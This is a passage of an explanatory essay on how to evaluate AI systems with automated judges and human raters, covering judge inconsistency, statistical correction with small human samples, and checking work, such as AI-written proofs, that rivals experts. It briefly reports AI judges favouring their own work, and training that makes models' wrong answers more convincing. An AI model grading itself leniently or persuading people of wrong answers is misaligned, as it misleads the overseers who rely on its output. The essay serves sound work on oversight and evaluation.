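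All these figures come from only ten answers, each scored by all three annotators, so they are very uncertain. The 96% is also hard to interpret, because the annotators read the judge's reasons before giving their opinion, which may have anchored them, and because an annotator could find both 60 and 80 acceptable for the same answer. Patel and colleagues were right to first collect independent scores, which are the better evidence.

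### The same judge on another run

A language model can give different scores to the same answer because its output is partly random. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models as judges three times each with identical instructions. On MT-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two conversations or declares a tie, even the most consistent model gave the same verdict all three times in 61.3% of cases.

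Organisers can turn off the randomness in a judge's answers, but the judge may then repeat the same mistake every time. In a test of whether summaries contradicted their source articles, all three models were slightly less accurate with randomness off than in an average single run with it on. Taking the majority verdict of three runs tripled the cost but made the models slightly more accurate, raising the best one from 79.4% to 80.6%.

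Newer judges are still inconsistent. When a model in Alexander's experiment graded the same AI-written project three times, its scores differed by almost four points on average, or about two for GPT-6 Sol. This variation would rarely matter for a project with 30 points to spare, but it can make small improvements meaningless. When AI systems revised their projects after feedback, about half of the score changes after the second revision were smaller than the grader's own variation.

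*MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector work, had one automated judge score 200 items per task ten times. The resulting uncertainty was small compared with the gap between strong and weak models, but about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking. The paper recommends reading the ranking as broad tiers.

Verdicts can vary more between automated judges than between repeated runs of the same judge. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports 86% consistency within a judge but only 76% agreement between judges. Repeated runs reduce only the variation within a judge, so a narrow margin of error calculated from ten runs of one judge omits a large source of uncertainty.

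### Grading its own developer's models

A judge may also favour work from its own model family, which may be why the GPT-5-based GDPval grader agreed less with experts about OpenAI's more capable models. Experts also agreed less with one another about strong systems, so some of that drop was to be expected. But the grader came closer to the experts' level of agreement on other companies' models, which suggests that harder comparisons don't fully explain the drop.

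An agreement figure can't show whether the grader favoured OpenAI, because it counts an error in OpenAI's favour the same as an error against it. To check for this, the researchers would need to publish the grader's win rate for each system beside the experts' win rate. If the grader's rates were ten points higher than the experts' for OpenAI's systems but only two points higher for everyone else's, that would be evidence of favouritism.

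Alexander reported that models graded their own final projects about nine points higher, on average, than the other six models did. Haiku 4.5 graded its own work 37 points higher than the others did and Gemini 3.8 Flash 23 points higher, while Opus 5.5 graded its own work seven points lower.

The difference between a judge's marks for its own work and the other judges' average combines self-preference with general leniency. Suppose a strict judge marks everyone else's work 12 points below the other judges' average, but its own work only seven points below. It favours its own work by five points, even though it marks that work lower than the other judges do. A lenient judge can look biased towards its own work when it is equally generous to everyone. The safest course is to use a judge from a developer with no system in the comparison. If every major developer is competing, organisers can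 leave out each judge's scores for its own company's systems, provided they first adjust for differences in strictness.

### Correcting the judge with a small human sample

Organisers don't have to choose between trusting a judge and discarding its scores. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small set of human ratings to correct a large set of automated ones. For an average score, the calculation is:

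corrected average = judge's average on all items − (judge's average − people's average on the shared items)

Suppose an automated judge passes 70% of 10,000 tour reports. Accountants rate a random 200 of them without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge passes 72% of those 200 and the accountants pass 64%, so the judge's pass rate is eight points too high. The corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 0.70 − (0.72 − 0.64) = 0.62.

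The accountants' ratings alone would have given an estimate of 64%. The corrected estimate is lower because the judge passed a slightly higher share of reports in the sample than in the full set, which suggests that the sampled reports happened to be slightly better than average.

The correction also makes the estimate more precise. Its uncertainty comes from the judge's average over all the reports and from the measured difference between the judge and the accountants:

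variance = (variance of the judge's scores / all items) + (variance of the difference / shared items)

The judge's yes/no scores have a variance of 0.21. If the difference between the judge's and the accountants' scores has a variance of 0.12, which corresponds to different verdicts on about 13% of the reports, then the variance of the estimated pass rate is 0.21/10,000 + 0.12/200, or about 0.00062. The accountants' own verdicts have a variance of about 0.23, so without the judge the firm would need 0.23/0.00062, or about 370, human ratings instead of 200 for the same precision. The true pass rate is probably between 57% and 67%.

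A poor judge can make the estimate less precise. If the judge and the accountants differed on 25% of the reports, with the same average gap, the 200 ratings would give only as much precision as about 185 ratings without the judge. Later versions of the method avoid this by giving the judge less weight when it often disagrees with people.

The method works only if the 200 reports are a random sample of the 10,000. If the accountants chose reports that looked interesting, the judge's error on those might differ from its error on the rest. The firm also needs a fresh sample for each system, as with any check of a judge. The method corrects the judge towards these accountants' verdicts, so if they all overlook the foreign tax, the corrected figure will contain the same mistake.

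### How much a weaker judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, any method of correcting the judge's bias can at most halve the number of human labels needed. The savings in their experiments were even smaller.

The limit applies to estimating how often a model is right when every answer is either right or wrong and the judge gives a yes/no verdict. It assumes that the human labels are correct and that automated verdicts are unlimited and free, which favors the judge. "No more accurate" means that the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers.

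With unlimited automated verdicts, the share of human labels saved is the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones, which limits the reduction. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge grades 90 of the 100 answers correctly. The judge then makes ten mistakes, as many as there are wrong answers to find.

| Judge's ten mistakes | Correlation squared | Human labels needed instead of 1,000 |
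|---|---|---|
| It rejects ten correct answers and catches every wrong one | 0.44 | about 560 |
| It misjudges 10% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones | 0.39 | about 610 |
| It approves all ten wrong answers | 0 | 1,000 |

In the last row, the judge approves every answer, so it contributes nothing despite being 90% accurate. Even in the first row, half of the answers it rejects are correct. As long as the judge is no more accurate than the model, the best possible saving approaches one half as the model improves but never exceeds it.

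The limit doesn't apply to the judge of the tour reports, because it agreed with the accountants on about 87% of the reports, while the system it graded produced an acceptable report about 62% of the time. A judge can be more accurate than the model it grades because it has a good rubric, a reference answer or a tool that runs the code. Checking a total against a spreadsheet is also easier than writing the report. But an organiser who uses last year's model to grade this year's strongest one will probably still have to pay for many human labels.

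### Choosing which items people should rate

A random sample is simple and fair, but it uses many human ratings on reports the judge almost certainly got right. The firm could run a second judge and have people rate more of the reports on which the two judges disagree.

Suppose the judges differ on 2,000 of the 10,000 reports. Accountants would disagree with the first judge on 40% of those reports, where it is 25 points too generous. They would disagree with it on 6% of the other 8,000, where it is just under four points too generous. The best split of the firm's 200 human ratings is about 80 from the first group and 120 from the second. Those 200 ratings would measure the first judge's error about as precisely as 250 ratings of randomly chosen reports.

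The firm must choose reports at random within each group and weight the results by the groups' real sizes. If it averaged all 200 differences equally, the disputed reports would count too much. The judge would appear to be 12 points too generous instead of eight, and the corrected pass rate would be 58% instead of 62%. The firm also shouldn't skip the reports on which both judges agree, because those contain the mistakes the judges share.

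Unell and colleagues choose items for a slightly different purpose, to estimate how well a judge agrees with people. Their method, Metric Match, first has several other models score every item and measures how well the judge agrees with them overall. It then draws 20 random sets of items, each as large as the budget for human ratings allows, and measures the judge's agreement with the other models within each set. People rate only the set whose agreement is closest to the overall figure.

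Across 15 datasets and four measures of agreement, Metric Match reduced the average error by 18.7% compared with random selection. Researchers could reach the same accuracy with about a third fewer human ratings. The method works to the extent that a set typical of the judge's agreement with other models is also typical of its agreement with people. If all the models overlook foreign tax, their scores can't help choose a set with the right share of foreign tours. Metric Match also has some bias in return for less random error, so a firm that needs a valid margin of error should use a properly weighted random sample.

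### Ranking systems and certifying one

A judge that scores every system eight points too high will still rank them correctly. To rank systems, organisers therefore need a judge whose errors are about the same for each system, and the gap between systems must be larger than the judge's variation from run to run.

Patel and colleagues had three small models from different developers each grade the answers of the same three AI systems to 615 questions. All three models produced the same overall ranking, although they agreed on the full order for only 35% of individual questions, because much of the disagreement averaged out. But three systems can be ranked in only six ways, and judges that agree with one another may share a bias that people don't have.

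An automated judge can rank two systems in the wrong order if it overrates one more than the other. Suppose accountants would pass 62% of system A's reports and 66% of system B's. If the judge's pass rate is eight points too high for A and two points too high for B, it will pass 70% of A's reports and 68% of B's, and rank the worse system first. Organisers should have people rate a random sample from both systems, without knowing which system wrote each report, and compare the judge's error on each system. They should check especially carefully when one system writes longer answers or comes from the judge's own developer. If the systems are very close, a few hundred human ratings may be too few to rule out a difference in error large enough to reverse the order.

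Certifying a single system is harder because the judge's leniency no longer cancels out. Suppose the firm will use a system only if at least 60% of its reports are good enough to send to clients. The judge passes 70% of them, but correcting for its leniency lowers the estimate to 62%, with a range of 57% to 67%. If the estimate stayed at 62%, the firm would need about 1,500 human ratings to raise the bottom of that range to 60%. The judge would still be useful, because without it the firm would need over 2,300.

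An automated judge may not reduce the human work needed to find rare but serious failures. In Rwanda, automated judges gave nearly every answer a perfect score for demographic bias, so the scores were little use for identifying answers doctors would object to. People would have to find such failures themselves. If accountants read 200 random reports and find no dangerous advice, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.5%, or 150 reports in 10,000. A firm that can't accept that risk needs more human ratings or an accountant to check each report before it goes out.

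## Can people still judge systems that match or exceed them?

Suppose an AI system's tour report treats the band's German income in a way the accountant has never seen. The system may have made a mistake, or it may have followed a tax rule she doesn't know. Failing every report that differs from what she would have written would make a system that is better than she is look worse, but she wouldn't really be checking if she passed everything that looks competent.

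A rater can judge work she could not have produced, but only if she has some advantage. The work may be easier to check than to produce, as when she adds up a column of figures that took a week to compile. Or she may know something the system doesn't, such as the amount of tax shown on a client's bank statement. Without either advantage, her rating mainly shows how the work looks to her.

Anyone can check that a completed sudoku follows the rules, however hard the puzzle was, but some work takes so long to check that even experts may give up. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes Tom Hales' proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. The proof combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations, and after years of review the referees at a leading journal could not certify all of it.

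Work can also have faults that the rater cannot see. Ten people who know no Russian could study a mistranslated Russian pump manual for a year without finding the error. The right tool can sometimes expose such a fault quickly. For example, the physicians who were satisfied with answers that cited non-existent publications could have searched for each title.

### How much easier is checking?

Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a GDPval task and 109 minutes, about 27% as long, to assess an AI system's attempt at it.

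An expert who checks every one of a model's attempts and redoes the bad ones saves time only if more than about 27% are good enough. In the 2025 test, GPT-5 passed that threshold and GPT-4o did not.

The experts spent 109 minutes, but they may have needed longer to find every fault. Finding a fault also takes longer as faults become rarer. If half of a system's reports contain a serious error, an accountant who spends 109 minutes on each report will find one about every three and a half hours. If only one report in 50 does, finding one will take her about 91 hours, and she may be less alert by then.

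### Agreement about stronger systems

In GDPval, experts agreed most about the weaker systems, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. If two accountants working independently each pick the better of two reports 90% of the time, they will agree on 82% of pairs. If the reports are closer in quality and each accountant picks the better one only 60% of the time, they will agree on 52% of pairs, even if they are just as careful.

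Low agreement among raters can mean that two reports are about equally good, or that one is better in a way most raters cannot see. Organisers can find out which by introducing a known difference. For example, they could change one tax figure in a copy of a strong report and ask accountants to choose between the two versions. If the accountants pick the correct version only half the time, they cannot reliably detect that kind of error, and their verdicts on other strong reports deserve less trust.

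Agreement among raters may rise again if a system becomes clearly better in ways they can see, such as thoroughness and organisation, even if its remaining errors become harder to find.

### Editors who preferred AI reviews

Inside Higher Ed reports that Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University compared 134 human reviews of scholarly papers with reviews written by Anthropic's Claude Opus. Three former editors of leading journals ranked ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review in 87% of their judgements. The human reviews came from a paid service that King and Worthington run and had hoped to justify keeping, so self-interest is unlikely to explain the result.

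If each editor ranked all ten pairs, 87% would be 26 of 30 judgements, but three judgements of the same pair are not three separate tests of the AI. If the AI review was better in nine of the ten pairs, the true rate could plausibly be between about 55% and nearly 100%. An automated judge, GPT-5.5, preferred the AI review in every pair it judged. The paper had not been peer reviewed when Inside Higher Ed described it.

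The result is reasonable evidence that the editors found the AI reviews more useful, but weaker evidence that the criticisms were correct, because an editor may prefer a review that covers more of the paper even if some of its points are wrong. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists assessed criticisms one at a time. They judged that 81.8% of the criticisms raised only by AI reviewers were correct.

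People can also prefer AI reviews while believing that those reviews miss things. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at AAAI-26, an AI conference, in which survey respondents rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. But 49.4% agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed.

Training AI systems to win human approval can widen the gap between the answers people prefer and the correct ones. Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that such training could make language models' wrong answers more convincing.

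### More proofs than people to check them

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems and formed 372 families of related results. On average, each result took about three hours of computing on the scale of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service.

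Some of the results impressed specialists. In *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, Roberts quotes Alex Kontorovich, chair of mathematics at Rutgers University, saying that one proof would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal", one of the highest honours in mathematics. But the day after the release, OpenAI removed three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

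If a qualified mathematician needed a week to check each of the 719 remaining manuscripts, one person would take about 15 years to check them all, while the model could produce another result in an afternoon. Sharing the work is difficult because only a few people may know a given problem well, and even they may struggle. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

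DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call the release "industrial pollution". They argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading it, criticising it and using it in their own work, and that a flood of unexamined manuscripts uses up the attention this requires. Their complaint applies most strongly to papers that only people can check. OpenAI also published computer-checked versions of about 42% of the results, although news reports differ on whether that means 42% of all the manuscripts or only of the main results.

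### What a machine-checked proof settles

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks each logical step of a proof written in a formal language. If Lean accepts a complete proof with no added assumptions, people can be very confident that the formal statement is true. They don't need to be better mathematicians than the system that wrote the proof.

People still need to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant. If someone mistypes a definition so that no number satisfies it, Lean will accept a proof of any claim about "all such numbers", because no number can make the claim false. People must also decide whether the result is new and matters.

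Checking a formal proof doesn't check the paper that accompanies it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a short example. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A faulty written proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0, although the original expression equals 1. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to translate this proof into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the resulting proof, which was sound, but the written proof was still wrong.

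Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's announced solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In one, the paper states a stronger bound than the corresponding Lean code proves. The researchers say the Lean code can't show that the paper is right, but they don't claim the paper is wrong. Hansen believes the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

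Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text. People can still compare a particular paper with its translation into code. *Unit* (2026), which describes a program for checking formal proofs, proposes pairing each named idea or step in the written proof with one item in the formal proof. This would make the comparison easier, but the written proof would have to be longer than usual, and a reader would still have to decide whether each pair matched.

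### Splitting the work and allowing more time

Organisers can make a large judgement manageable by splitting it into smaller ones. The 45 scientists who assessed reviews spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms, just under ten minutes each. A scientist can often judge whether a paper omitted a control group more easily than whether a whole review is good. Narrow factual criteria also produced the near-perfect agreement among experts in Google DeepMind's MKA test.

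Checking work part by part helps only if someone also checks that the parts cover the whole job and support its conclusion. Otherwise, the work may be bad even though each part is correct, as when every line of a tour report is right but the report omits a country.

Extra time helps when work is slow to check, but even years may not be enough, as the Kepler referees found. Their failure led Hales to look for a way to check the proof by computer. OpenAI now faces a similar problem with a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. It is withholding the proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Until then, outside experts cannot look for errors the committee might miss.

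### Judges who already know the answer

Raters have an advantage if they have already solved the problem. In February 2026, OpenAI tried ten problems from First Proof, a challenge whose authors had found solutions themselves. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish on such problems without expert review.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research that has no single right answer. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, whose findings the agents could not look up. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if they were reviewing for a leading conference.

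The authors gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but their conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. One agent tested a few signals inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no useful signal existed. A rater who checked only whether the code ran and the numbers matched could have missed this error.

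The authors knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems but consider the papers unambiguously poor. They repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures. They also looked for signs that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a paper more convincing, and found none. Two questions are too few to show how well AI systems do research in general, and newer models may do better.

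Each test with this method also needs an unpublished study and days of an expert's time. The method cannot assess answers to unsolved questions, where a system that exceeds its judges would be most valuable. But organisers can use solved questions to test the raters. If experts who don't know the solution to a question often accept wrong answers, their approval of answers to unsolved questions should count for less.

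### Waiting for real outcomes

The firm could also wait to see whether the tax authority accepts the band's claim. That outcome doesn't depend on how well written the report was. But it may take a year, by which time the firm may be using a different system. The authority might also approve a faulty claim without examining it, and the band may never learn about a refund missing from the report.

Someone may still have to judge what the outcome was. Mao's two human raters, for example, often disagreed about whether later papers had answered an astronomy question. Waiting for an outcome is also unacceptable when a wrong answer could kill a patient, so outcomes are better for checking a rating protocol afterwards than for deciding whether to release a dangerous system.

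### Raters with AI assistants

A second AI system can point out possible faults for a rater to check. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich says that many mathematicians already run their drafts through a model. A chart with his article shows the results of a search for counterexamples to papers' claims, which found major errors in 5.95% of 656 papers from before August 2026 and in 1.46% of 137 papers from August and September. The fall is consistent with authors using AI to catch errors before posting, but the later figure is only two papers, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

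Kirgis and colleagues found that AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts, but mixed the most damaging ones with many minor ones. The agents treated them all as similarly important. Both papers were bad, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised bad papers or would have rejected good ones too. One outside AI reviewer had recommended accepting early drafts.

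A rater must also be able to check the criticism. The mathematician writing in Information Age asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of OpenAI's high-profile results and got the answer that the result was "a serious hallucination". That should prompt an expert to look closely, but someone who can't follow the proof can't tell whether the paper or the criticism is wrong.

The main objection to AI assistance is that raters who use it are no longer independent. They may anchor on the AI's assessment, and a panel whose members all use the same assistant may miss the same problems it does. The concern is realistic because AI reviewers' criticisms overlap more than those of human reviewers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, two AI reviewers overlapped in 20.9% of their specific criticisms, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers.

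Supporters can reply that a rater can benefit from a criticism without trusting it. If an assistant points out that the tour report omits Danish tax, the accountant can check the Danish file herself. Independent ratings are also of little use if all the unaided raters miss the fault.

Organisers can keep much of both advantages by having raters record a verdict before seeing any criticism. Suppose each accountant has a 50% chance of finding a hidden tax error, the assistant has an 80% chance, and they miss errors independently.

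| How the panel works | Chance that someone finds the error |
|---|---|
| One accountant, unaided | 50% |
| Three accountants, unaided | 87.5% |
| Three accountants who look only where the assistant points | 80% |
| Three accountants who check unaided, then read the assistant's criticisms | 97.5% |

A single accountant would do better by following the assistant, but a panel of three would do worse if its members stopped looking for errors themselves. The 97.5% figure is optimistic, because an error that is hard for accountants to see may also be hard for the assistant. Organisers could measure the real benefit by planting errors in some reports and randomly giving half the accountants the assistant's criticisms. They should count false alarms as well as errors found, since an accountant who accepts every criticism will also fail sound reports.
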